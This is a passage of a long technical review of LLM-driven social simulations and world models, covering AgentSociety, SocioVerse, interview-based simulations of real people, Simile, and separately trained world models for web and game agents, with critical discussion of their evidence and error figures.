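| Debate about gun control | 52% grew more polarized when they heard only their own side, against 39% without intervention | No data on real opinions |
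| Inflammatory messages about a real scandal in Xuzhou, China | They spread further than neutral ones, and suspending accounts worked better than cutting ties | General agreement with earlier research |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Consumption rose and depression scores fell | Same directions as in a trial in Texas |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | The share of people travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered | Daily trips in location data |
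| Campaigns for low-carbon travel in Beijing | All six campaigns reduced estimated emissions | General agreement with earlier research |

In the gun-control experiment's third group, agents received only arguments from the other side. Of these agents, 89 percent became more moderate and the other 11 percent changed sides, so none kept their original position or became more extreme. Piao and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing views could reduce polarization. A simpler explanation is that the language model shifts toward whatever argument it has just read, much as Isabella in Smallville accepted nearly every suggestion for her party.

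For the basic-income experiment, Piao and colleagues simulated two economies with a population modelled on Texas, introduced the payment in one at step 96, and compared the two over the next 24 steps. The agents filled in a standard questionnaire to measure depression. Getting the direction of the effects on spending and depression right is weak evidence, since most people would guess that extra money raises spending and lifts spirits. A policymaker would want to know how large the effects are and how long they last.

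In the Beijing experiment, six research teams had one simulated day and a limited budget to persuade 200 residents through conversations, posters and public announcements. The teams that appealed to personal moral obligation generally did better than those that told residents what others expected of them. Piao and colleagues point to earlier research with the same finding, but the language model's training data may well have included that research, and the experiment included only six campaigns.

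The hurricane experiment is the only one that directly compares simulated and real behavior over time. It gave weather updates to 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, and plotted their daily trips against real ones from 28 August to 5 September. The two curves have similar shapes and differ most around the peak of the storm, but Piao and colleagues give no figure for the error. Their "landfall" phase, 31 August to 2 September, is also too early for South Carolina. Dorian was then approaching and striking the Bahamas, and it reached the Carolina coast only on 5 and 6 September. Those three days were also the Labor Day weekend, so the holiday may explain part of the real drop in trips.

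### When the formula beat the language model

In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) independently compared AgentSociety with CitySim, an extended version of AgentSociety whose agents also use memories and preferences to choose destinations. They simulated about 500 people in Greater Paris for seven days and 500 in Shanghai for ten, and compared the simulated movements with records of real residents. CitySim's code is not public, so they rebuilt it from its published description.

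They measured the error in trip lengths as the average change in length needed to make the simulated trips match the real ones. In Shanghai, the error was 8.7 km for AgentSociety and 4.0 km for CitySim, while two samples of real people differed by 0.5 km. In Paris, the errors were 14.8 km for AgentSociety and 7.5 km for CitySim. Part of AgentSociety's error came from a bug. When a need prompted a trip, the program could draw the destination from every place on the map, so a hungry agent might cross the city to a place that served no food. Santos and colleagues fixed this in their version of CitySim, which explains some of the difference in error between the two simulators.

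For the busiest parts of the city, the order reversed. On a measure that combines errors in place and time, where lower is better, AgentSociety scored 608 and CitySim 749 in Paris, and 114 and 433 in Shanghai. Santos and colleagues suggest that the simple gravity formula reproduces crowded areas better than CitySim's method of having a language model choose. CitySim's longer prompts and its agents' hobbies also kept the agents at home more. An agent might look for a bird-watching site when an ordinary park would have been enough.

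AgentSociety's agents in Paris mostly went to the right areas, but their activity often peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late. This fits the division of labour, because the formula played a large part in choosing the place, while the language model's plan set the time. Both simulators used Qwen-2.5-32B, which was already old by 2026. A newer model might time activities more accurately, but it would still need the rule that sends hungry people to places with food.

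### A lake in code and a world run by a game master

GovSim and Concordia are at opposite extremes in how they divide the world between code and language models. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and discuss them. Code subtracts the total catch from the stock, doubles what is left up to the 100-ton limit, and ends the run if the stock falls below five tons.

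If each agent takes ten tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, and the group can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake shrinks to 80 tons after one month and to 40 after two, and the third month's fishing empties it. Most of the language models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource within a simulated year, and even the best survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Because the lake follows a simple rule, anyone can calculate the sustainable catch and attribute the collapse to the agents' choices.

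Concordia, a library that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, also uses a language model to run the environment. This model is called the game master, after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. An agent states what it is trying to do, such as buying the last loaf in the bakery. The game master is an explicit world model because it decides whether the attempt succeeds and describes the result to everyone who would notice.

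A language model acting as game master can handle actions that no programmer foresaw, such as trading a bicycle for bread, but it may also let two agents buy the same last loaf. Concordia lets designers guard against such errors by storing money or possessions as variables, which returns part of the simulated world to coded rules.

### SocioVerse and its pool of ten million users

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SocioVerse*, call their framework a world model for social simulation. It has four components, each meant to bring one aspect of the simulation into line with reality:

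- The social environment supplies news, statistics and a personal feed of posts.
- The user engine selects people who match the population under study.
- The scenario engine sets the form of contact: a questionnaire, an interview, a behavioural experiment or an exchange on social media.
- The behaviour engine produces the responses. It can use language models or, for people with little influence, the cheaper equations of older simulations.

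The user engine draws on 71 million posts from about 1 million accounts on X and 9.2 million on Rednote, a Chinese social network. Few users state their income or politics, so Zhang and colleagues had language models label a sample and human annotators check the labels, then trained small classifiers to label the rest. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75 percent for consumption level to 95 percent for education.

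| Test | Agents | Result | What the answers were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 331,836 | 92.2% of states correct, typical error in vote share 3.7 points | Actual results by state |
| Attitudes to the release of ChatGPT | 20,000 | Error of 0.055 with the best model | Answers from other simulated users |
| Household spending in China | 16,000 | Error of 0.026 with the best model | Official statistics |

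The election score of 92.2 percent matches 47 correct out of 51, counting Washington, DC. As a baseline, predicting that every state would vote as it had four years earlier would have got 46 right in 2020 and 45 in 2024. In the battleground states, the same language model (Qwen2.5-72b) got 80 percent right, with a typical error of 3.1 points, more than the gap between the candidates in the closest states.

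Zhang and colleagues also reran the battleground states with parts of the system removed. Removing the users' past posts raised Qwen's typical error only from 3.1 to 3.3 points. Also replacing the real mix of voters with a random one raised it to 37 points. The system's accuracy therefore came mostly from the census and survey data. Those data included each voter's party and ideology, which leaves a language model fairly little to infer about the vote.

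The "ground truth" in the ChatGPT test consists of answers that language models gave when playing real Rednote users who had discussed ChatGPT. A low error therefore means that two groups of simulated users gave similar answers, and both could be wrong about the real users.

The spending test does use outside data, with official figures for 31 regions. Given their incomes, the agents divided their spending among eight categories. All the models had their largest errors on housing, between 0.05 and 0.12, while their errors on daily necessities were 0.01 or less. Housing costs depend heavily on the local market and on when a family bought its home, which are both hard to infer from an income and a short profile.

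Zhang and colleagues have built only part of SocioVerse, and all three tests are questionnaires. Each agent answers once, and no answer changes another agent's situation. The tests therefore measure how well SocioVerse describes a population at one moment. They don't test its transition function, the part that would make it a world model in the usual sense.

### A storm warning, step by step

In AgentSociety, a researcher can send every resident a hurricane warning. The table traces the warning to Dana, an invented resident who is at work.

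| What happens | What determines it |
|---|---|
| The warning reaches Dana and enters her memory | Code |
| Her fear rises from 1 to 7, and safety becomes her most urgent need | Language model |
| She decides to leave work, buy food and go home | Language model |
| She looks for a supermarket within two kilometres | Language model |
| She goes to one of the three in range | Code (the gravity formula) |
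| The drive takes 25 minutes because the roads are full | Code |
| She decides to spend twice her usual amount | Language model |
| The money leaves her account | Code |
| She writes to her brother, telling him to leave the coast | Language model |
| The supervisor lets the message through and the system delivers it | Code |
| Her brother decides that she is exaggerating and stays | Language model |

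The table omits some things that matter in a real storm. The supermarket doesn't run out of bread, because the economy has no supply shocks, and a road floods only if someone has written code to flood it. The example weather module in *Environment Modules*, a guide to AgentSociety 2, represents the weather as one word and a temperature. An agent that asks about it gets a sentence such as "The weather in Columbia is rainy with 15°C", and the language model has to supply everything else about the storm.

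AgentSociety's developers now recommend the second version, AgentSociety 2, for new projects. Researchers can type instructions to it in plain English. AgentSociety 2's *Interacting with AgentSociety* gives examples such as changing the weather and telling all agents to go home. According to AgentSociety 2's *Core Concepts*, a router then generates a short program that calls a function in the environment. The function is still fixed code, but whether the right one runs now depends on how the router interprets the instruction.

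### What the rules fix and what they leave open

The simulator's code prevents Dana from getting home a minute after leaving work or spending the same dollar twice, whichever language model plays her. These rules are an explicit world model of traffic and bookkeeping, and a researcher can check its driving times against real journeys.

But code guarantees only what someone has put into it. For example, it conserves money if every payment into one account leaves another. When Piao and colleagues gave each resident $1,000 a month, they named no tax or lender to fund it. Consumption will rise in an economy that receives free money, almost regardless of how its residents think, but the effect might be quite different if the government had to raise taxes for the same payment.

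The language model generates Dana's fear and her brother's scepticism, and no rule in the simulator prevents their reactions from being swapped. The traffic equations can calculate the length of the jam once 300 cars are on the coast road, but whether 300 people flee or 30 depends on what the language model has learned about people and hurricanes.

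## The case for leaving the world model inside the language model

Dana's decision to go home before the hurricane came from a language model that nobody had trained to predict evacuations. The argument for leaving such knowledge there has five premises:

- Text records how people behave in a vast range of situations, so a model trained to predict text has to learn a good deal about behaviour.
- A memory or a well-chosen prompt can bring out the part of that knowledge that fits a particular person.
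- Nobody has a comparable record of state transitions for whole societies, so a separately trained model would have too little to learn from.
- Social situations are open-ended, and no designer can list in advance everything a fixed state would need.
- Each better language model improves the simulation, and nobody has to retrain anything else.

If all five hold, a separate world model takes a lot of work and adds little.

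### What text records about people

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) argues that language models are suited to social simulation because they are trained on books, websites and social media posts that show people expressing themselves and interacting in many ways. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model learns about people from web text alone. They gave three multiple-choice tasks to 85 models that had the same architecture and source of text but different amounts of training computation. The models had to predict how demographic groups answered the World Values Survey, what participants in psychology experiments did next, and how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their earlier answers going back to 1986.

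On all three tasks, error fell steadily as computation rose. Computation explained 97 percent of the variation in error for the experiments, 88 percent for the 2019 answers and 85 percent for the survey. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so these results support the first premise.

But text mostly records what people say. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, calls the difference between words and actions the "say-do gap". Someone may write about eating less meat and still buy bacon every week, and only the writing reaches the web. Text also covers some populations better than others. Ziems and colleagues found that models improved more slowly on the opinions of groups that appear less in English web text. On some tasks, such as matching people's aversion to risk, larger models did no better than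 smaller ones.

### Simulations of 1,052 real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people, whom they could also question, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since revised and retitled the study, and the new version replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5.

The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, race, education, party and other characteristics. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer, which began by asking for their life story and asked follow-up questions about their answers. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances), a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money at stake, and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later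 they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could see how consistently people answer the same questions.

For each participant, the researchers put some information about the person into the prompt of a frozen model and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers they wanted to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

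| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Correlation with personality scores | Error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common or average answer | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
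| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The study is best known for a figure from its first version, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats: agents built from interviews predicted survey answers 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own. In the revised version, the figure is 87 percent (69.4 divided by 79.5). Giving everyone the sample's most common answer already scores 75 percent by the same calculation. Interviews close half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, interviews and survey answers together close two thirds, and demographics barely help.

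The interviews helped mainly because of the facts they contained. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only to 68.7 percent, and when they deleted 80 percent of each interview at random, it was still 67.1 percent. The model found some answers in the transcript and inferred others. For instance, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that this person probably had no workplace supervisor. It would be combining a fact from the transcript with knowledge about students and jobs in its weights, which is how context should work under the second premise.

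In the economic games, no version of the prompt predicted people's choices reliably better than guessing the average choice. The simulated players also stayed closer to the choice that earns the most money than real players did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Accurate simulations of individuals also don't guarantee an accurate population. The real participants' attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with political ideology, compared with 0.57 for simulations built from demographics and 0.38 for those built from interviews and survey answers. A town populated with even the better simulations would start out more divided along political lines than the people it represents.

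Park and two coauthors later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a third coauthor holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. The revision tests a second language model but reuses the original participants, so it doesn't replicate the study with new people.

### Interaction and time

As in SocioVerse's questionnaires, the simulated people answer alone and never affect one another. Park and colleagues chose a two-week gap between rounds because few attitudes should shift in that time. This makes the second round a good measure of consistency but leaves almost no change to predict, so the study doesn't test the transition function.

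When agents do interact, one agent's error becomes part of the situation another responds to. When Sequoia Capital asked about this, Park distinguished simulations that converge from those that diverge. Social networks nearly always develop a few highly connected hubs, for example, so small errors in individual behaviour hardly affect that result. An election can go either way, so Park would run the simulation perhaps 100 times and count the outcomes. Counting outcomes measures how much the simulation varies but not how accurate it is, because all 100 runs use the same language model and share any bias it has.

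The long-running American study that Ziems and colleagues used does test change over time, though still one person at a time. The steady fall in error did not make predictions in that study much better. Across 35 larger models, accuracy on the 2019 answers improved more slowly with scale than accuracy on most opinion and behaviour tasks.

### Scarce records and open-ended situations

The simulated web shop in the first section could supply 70,000 recorded episodes for training a predictor, but no country can supply that many comparable recessions. As Park says in another interview, Latent Space's *Simulation*, "the world is our ground truth, but it happens once". A defender of implicit world models can add that text contains accounts of thousands of strikes, bank runs and elections, though people write far more about dramatic events than about, for example, bank runs that never started.

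A separate model can, however, learn from smaller units than whole societies. Panel surveys follow the same people for decades, and experiments record what happens after a controlled change. Where such records exist, even a simple trained model does well. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, which contain no language model, on demographics and survey answers. The trees predicted 72.6 percent of answers correctly, compared with 72.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 when it was given interviews and survey answers.

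However, the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting, while Claude had not and could have attempted a question that nobody had asked before. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing a small specialised model with Claude Opus 5.5 working from a few examples. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On opinion surveys of the kinds used in training, both models had an error of 6.1 percent. On new questions, the specialised model's error was 4.7 percent and Claude's was 3.3 percent.

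The fourth premise has force because new questions are common in a society. Someone modelling a café can list the price and the number of customers, but probably won't think to include the owner's former husband, who has started drinking his coffee there. A written description can include him as soon as he matters. Zhu points out, though, that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A model of bread sales before a storm can leave out the former husband without much loss, but the designer may also leave out something that turns out to matter, such as a rumour that the bakery is about to close.

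The premise favours describing the state in text over using a fixed list of variables, but that doesn't require an implicit world model. An explicit one can also use text, as the trained simulators in *From Word to World* do.

### Whether a better language model gives a better simulation

Park and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same participants directly tests the last premise. The newer model gave 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more correct survey answers with every kind of prompt and had better personality scores, but it showed no consistent improvement on the economic games. Part of the survey gain came from steadier answers. GPT-4o varied more between runs, and after a statistical correction for this unreliability, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey.

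The newer model did worse on some measures of the whole population. With demographic prompts, GPT-4o's answers had 94 percent of the spread of real people's answers, and Claude's had 70 percent. With interviews, GPT-4o typically overstated an experiment's effect by a factor of 3.3, and Claude by a factor of 5.2. A researcher who upgraded the model to predict individuals better would also have made the simulated population more uniform and its reactions more extreme.

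*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, suggests one cause. Tuning a model to follow instructions teaches it to settle on a single best response. This tuning improved simulation on questions where people mostly agree and harmed it where they disagree. People disagree on many of the questions that interest a government or a campaign.

Researchers don't have to retrain a world model after upgrading the language model, but they do have to validate the simulation again. A commercial model's behaviour may change between versions whether they want it to or not.

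### A proof that capable agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built or trained one separately. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that model.

Suppose an espresso machine sometimes fails to start, and we want to know how often by studying only the barista agent that uses it. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: press the button ten times and get at most six coffees, or press it ten times and get more than six. The agent's first action shows which of the two it is attempting. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so by repeating the question with other thresholds and noting where the agent switches, we can estimate the machine's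 success rate. Goals with more steps allow a finer estimate. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.37 for an agent that manages 5 sub-goals, 0.11 for one that manages 51, and 0.03 for one that manages 501.

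Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

If language-model agents become general enough to meet these conditions, they will contain world models whether or not anyone adds them. However, the conditions don't describe simulated people well.

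| What the proof assumes | What happens in a society |
|---|---|
| Every state can be reached from every other | A bankrupt café may never reopen, and the dead don't return |
| Transition probabilities stay the same | People change how they respond to prices, laws and one another |
| The agent observes the whole state | People can't see one another's beliefs |
| The agent's choices involve no randomness | Language models usually draw their words at random |
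| The agent is nearly as good at reaching goals as the best possible agent | A faithful simulacrum fails where the real person would |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are random or only partly visible to the agent, and to somewhat less general agents. The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix, because researchers judge a simulated person by resemblance to a real one, and many real people are bad at reaching their goals.

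The proof also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that excelled in Smallville would contain an accurate model of Smallville, including shops that let people in after closing time, but that model might be a poor guide to any real town. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the agent with 51 sub-goals could be wrong by 0.02, twice the probability itself. Rare transitions such as bank runs and revolutions are among the events that people most want a simulated society to predict.

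The proof also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build explicit world models. They argue that if a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, designers may as well tackle that problem directly and gain a model they can inspect.

### What Simile is building

Park no longer defends the strict version of this position. Simile, which Park founded with the computer scientists Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, says it aims to build "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation". Park told Sequoia Capital that current models had "plateaued" in their ability to simulate people because their developers train them to be rational and to solve problems with right answers. The claim of a plateau is too strong for surveys, given the gains from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, but it matches the results on economic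 games.

In the Latent Space interview, Park says that prompting is enough if the model has already learned how the relevant part of the world works and only has to react to a situation, but that someone must change its weights if it has to learn new "social physics". Simile collects three kinds of data for this purpose: long interviews, records of behaviour such as purchases, and randomised experiments, in which researchers change one thing and compare the results. Park values the experiments most because they show what causes people to act differently. To give choices real consequences, an experimenter can set up an online shop and send participants what they buy.

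The company trains one model for populations and another for individuals. Each takes a description of the people and of what they encounter, and predicts their response. This comes close to an explicit social world model because anyone with access could test its predictions separately, but it predicts only a response, not a person's complete next state. Park has given up the frozen model but still expects a whole society's behaviour to emerge from many such simulated people interacting. Simile has no separate model of society as a whole.

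The interview study gives some independent reason to think training helps. Park and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download and modify, and trained it on other participants' interviews and answers. Its survey accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. A version trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so the training worked only when combined with detailed information about each person. In the economic games, the trained model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Simile hopes that data from experiments with real stakes will correct this. However, most of the public evidence for its models comes from the company itself, and forecasting real events is a harder test than predicting survey answers.

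## How a separately trained world model works beside a frozen language model, and the case for it

Simile changes the weights of the language model it uses to simulate people. Another approach keeps the language model frozen and adds a second model, often much smaller, trained only to predict what follows an action. The language model still suggests actions, but the second model predicts their results.

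### One turn of the loop

An agent built this way repeats four steps:

1. The frozen language model reads the current state and proposes several actions.
2. The world model predicts the next state for each action.
3. A scorer rates each predicted state by how well it serves the goal. The scorer can be a formula, another trained model or the language model itself.
4. The agent takes the action with the best score, observes the real result and starts again from there.

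In the café example, with invented numbers, the owner sells 200 coffees a day at $3.00. The language model proposes two actions, and the scorer is a formula for expected takings.

| Proposed action | Predicted customers tomorrow | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price to $3.30 | 180 (probability 0.6) or 150 (0.4) | $554.40 |
| Keep the price at $3.00 | 200 (probability 0.9) or 190 (0.1) | $597.00 |

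The first figure is 0.6 × 180 × $3.30 plus 0.4 × 150 × $3.30. The agent keeps the old price. If the world model predicted 190 customers after the rise instead, takings would be $627 and the agent would raise the price, even though the language model and scorer were unchanged.

Training on records of past transitions adjusts the world model's weights to maximise

Σ log P(next state | state, action)

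where the sum runs over all the records. Say one record shows that 180 customers came after a 30-cent rise. If the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.6, the record contributes log 0.6, or −0.51. Raising the probability to 0.8 improves the contribution to −0.22, but probabilities must add up to 1, so other outcomes lose what this one gains. Records of similar days on which only 150 people came pull the other way. The best compromise gives each outcome a probability equal to how often it occurred.

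The formula contains no goal, so a café owner who would rather have more customers than more revenue can keep the same world model and change only the scorer.

### A world model for web pages

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, built this loop for an agent that carries out tasks on websites, where mistakes can include buying the same non-refundable ticket twice. They first tested whether language models could already predict the result of an action. Four leading models of the time were given a page and an action and had to pick the next page from two similar candidates. The models averaged 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second test measured whether knowing the results would help an agent choose. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53 percent of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73 percent when it could also read the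 true result of each action.

To create training data, a language model generated 870 tasks and GPT-4o-mini attempted them, producing 14,000 transitions. Even a simplified web page takes about 4,000 tokens, and a click usually changes very little of it, so a model trained to write out the whole next page would mostly learn to copy the current one. Chae and colleagues therefore used a matching algorithm to list the elements that each action added, deleted or updated, and had a language model turn the list into a short description, for instance of a changed price. They trained the world model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to predict that description from the page, the action and the user's instruction.

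GPT-4o, with its weights frozen, then proposed actions, the world model described the likely effect of each, and a second small model scored the descriptions. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, success rose from 12.8 to 16.6 percent. Another agent, which tried actions in the environment and backtracked, improved from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. Trying actions thus helped somewhat more than predicting their effects, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the agent using the world model. On a live website, the backtracking agent also could not undo a purchase.

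These success rates are two years old and tell us little about today's agents, but the differences between websites are more informative. With GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions, the world model's predictions nearly doubled success on map tasks, from 11.6 to 22.3 percent, but barely changed it on shopping tasks, from 18.8 to 19.3 percent. Chae and colleagues suggest that a shop's search results vary too much for the world model to learn how they behave. On Mind2Web, a second benchmark, predictions added ten points on new tasks at familiar websites, two points on unfamiliar websites, and less than one point on websites in unfamiliar fields. This pattern suggests that the model learned how particular websites work, although Chae and colleagues describe the results as strong generalization.

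They also took the design apart, on 200 of the WebArena tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| World model trained to describe changes | 22.0% |
| No predictions (the scorer uses only the page and the action) | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted with two examples, as the world model | 17.5% |
| World model trained to write the whole next page | 14.5% |

The top two rows differ by eight tasks, which could be chance. Still, a separate world model with the wrong output format did worse than no world model.

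The world model wrote out its predictions, so one of the researchers' colleagues could compare them with the real pages. Of 50 flawed predictions, 42 percent included things that weren't there, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26 percent were wrong about how web pages work, and 24 percent were true but too vague to help.

Predicting changes has since become common. Li and colleagues report that WebDreamer independently found descriptions of changes about as useful as full pages for scoring a click, although the descriptions got worse faster than other formats as the agent looked further ahead. DynaWeb, a later system, applies the predicted change to the old page to produce a complete new page, which it uses for the next prediction. The datasets have also grown, from Chae and colleagues' 14,000 single steps to WebWorld's 1.06 million real browsing sessions.

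### Causal variables learned from pictures

Unlike web pages, many environments aren't already text. In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) trained a world model on images and gave it a text interface. They tested it in a simulated kitchen and on a small grid with cars, obstacles and traffic lights, where cars move by themselves when the light is green.

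One network in the world model compresses the image into a list of numbers, and a second rearranges the list so that different numbers track different *causal variables*, such as the position of the blue car or the colour of a light. A transition model takes this list and an action in plain English, such as toggling the cyan traffic light, and predicts the next list. Another component learns from a small set of labelled images which numbers belong to which variable, and fixed rules turn the result into a sentence like "The blue car is at (2,3)". To predict several steps ahead, the transition model takes its own predicted lists as input, without generating the images in between.

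The rearranging is the difficult part because many different lists of numbers can reproduce the same images equally well. Gkountouras and colleagues use BISCUIT, an earlier method that assumes an action either affects a variable or leaves it alone, and that each variable has its own pattern of being affected. If some actions change the light but not the car, and others do the reverse, the method can separate the two.

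A small frozen language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, proposed actions and judged the predicted states, while a search procedure explored sequences of actions. In the baseline, the same language model also made the predictions, from a description of the environment and two relevant examples. These are the results on the grid:

| Steps | Correct predictions, causal model | Correct predictions, language model | Goals reached with causal model | Goals reached with language model |
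|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 22.0% | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 8.5% | 73% | 11% |
| 6 | 79.7% | 4.5% | 46% | 8% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% | 42% | 6% |

In the kitchen, the causal model was also more accurate overall, with 63 percent of four-step predictions correct against 11 percent. It was worse at predicting what happens when someone picks up an object (43 percent against 69), partly because it treated the three coordinates of an object's position as unrelated.

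The causal model won by huge margins, but it had trained on a million images of the grid, while the language model had two examples. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary predictor trained on the same images, which might also have won easily. So the experiment supports training a separate model more clearly than it supports making that model causal.

Later work pursues the same aim in different settings. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey, proposes that teams of agents build and refine a shared causal model by running experiments. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026), agents work with software services such as payment and shipping instead of images. Each service has its own small predictive model, and the system learns which services affect which others by checking whether an action in one is repeatedly followed by a change in another.

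### World models written as programs

A world model can also be a computer program that a language model writes. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes its language model as building a simulation of the world rather than simulating the world itself. The agent acts and records what happens. The language model then writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward. The system tests the function on the records, shows the language model some of the transitions the function got wrong, and asks for a repair, up to 50 times. Sometimes the system picks a less accurate program that has had fewer repair attempts, because further repairs to the most accurate one may not improve it.

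When several programs fit the same few records, WorldCoder prefers one in which the goal is reachable. This optimism leads the agent to test whether it can reach the goal, which suits a puzzle that it can restart. The same optimism would bias a forecast of a tax's effects.

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that once the program exists, an ordinary planner can run it without calling the language model. However, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, refining and querying such simulators can use a lot of resources. WorldCoder also assumes that the agent can observe the world completely and that the same action always has the same result, so it cannot model customers.

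PoE-World drops both assumptions. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts, each of which covers one regularity. For a video game, one might state that touching a skull kills the player. The model multiplies the experts' probabilities together, each raised to the power of a weight θ:

P(next state | history) ∝ Π p_i(next state | history)^θ_i

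The sign ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. In an invented café example, one expert (people dislike price rises) gives a regular a 0.3 chance of staying and has a weight of 1. Another (regulars are loyal) gives a 0.8 chance and has a weight of 2. The product for staying is 0.3 × 0.8², or 0.192, and the product for leaving is 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.028. After rescaling, the probability that the regular stays is 0.87. As before, training chooses the weights that maximise the probability of what was observed, and it deletes experts whose weights fall close to zero.

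PoE-World used less than a minute of play to write over 4,000 lines of code to model the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly let the player fly. An agent planning with PoE-World reached the game's first key in five of nine attempts, while no other method in the comparison reached it. At *Pong*, the agent lost by about 12 points, compared with 17 for WorldCoder, while a conventional learner trained for 20 million steps won by 17. PoE-World also needed software that turned each frame into a list of objects, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt by hand for each game.

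*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) is the design closest to a social world, and was tested on a simulated coffee shop and a theme park. A program written by a language model handles the part of the state that changes with certainty, such as the payment for an oven, and a probabilistic network handles the rest, such as how many customers come. The network is a diagram of which variables influence which, with small neural networks that estimate the probabilities. CASSANDRA looks for a diagram that fits the recorded data, has few links and is rated plausible by the language model. In the coffee shop, it found that satisfied customers raise the number of customers on the same day, which the written description of the shop had left out. It also drew a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

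Lymperopoulos and colleagues then swapped in other versions of the diagram and let each agent run the shop for 50 days:

| How the model links uncertain variables | Typical error in predicting money | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA's diagram | 128.8 | 9,951 |
| No links | 126.1 | 4,853 |
| Diagram found without the language model's judgement | 127.3 | 1,670 |
| Variables linked in a random chain | 133.2 | 988 |

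The four models predict about equally well, but the shop earns ten times as much with the first as with the last. A shop changes little from one day to the next, so any of the models can get a low average error. But average error over ordinary days hardly measures how well a model predicts what happens when the owner does something different, which is what planning depends on.

In the theme park, 95 percent of CASSANDRA's runs avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 27 percent for a similar planner that relied on a language model's predictions. Part of that gap may come from speed. CASSANDRA took 11 seconds per prediction and the language model took 222. Both planners had about an hour per decision, so CASSANDRA could examine about 20 times as many futures. In both businesses, a program simulated the customers, and real customers may not follow rules that a short search can find.

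### The argument for keeping the predictor separate

Proponents of a separate world model first argue that it is easier to maintain. Engineers can tell its faults from the policy's, so they can repair it by itself. CASSANDRA replaces one function at a time and keeps the new one only if it also improves predictions on held-out records. In Song and Cai's system, engineers can add or remove a link between two services without full retraining.

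A world model can be repaired without retraining. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* describes WMRL, in which a frozen language model predicts the scores of AI experiments and a simple fitted curve converts its predictions into realistic ones. This is possible because the predictions are a separate output, whichever model makes them.

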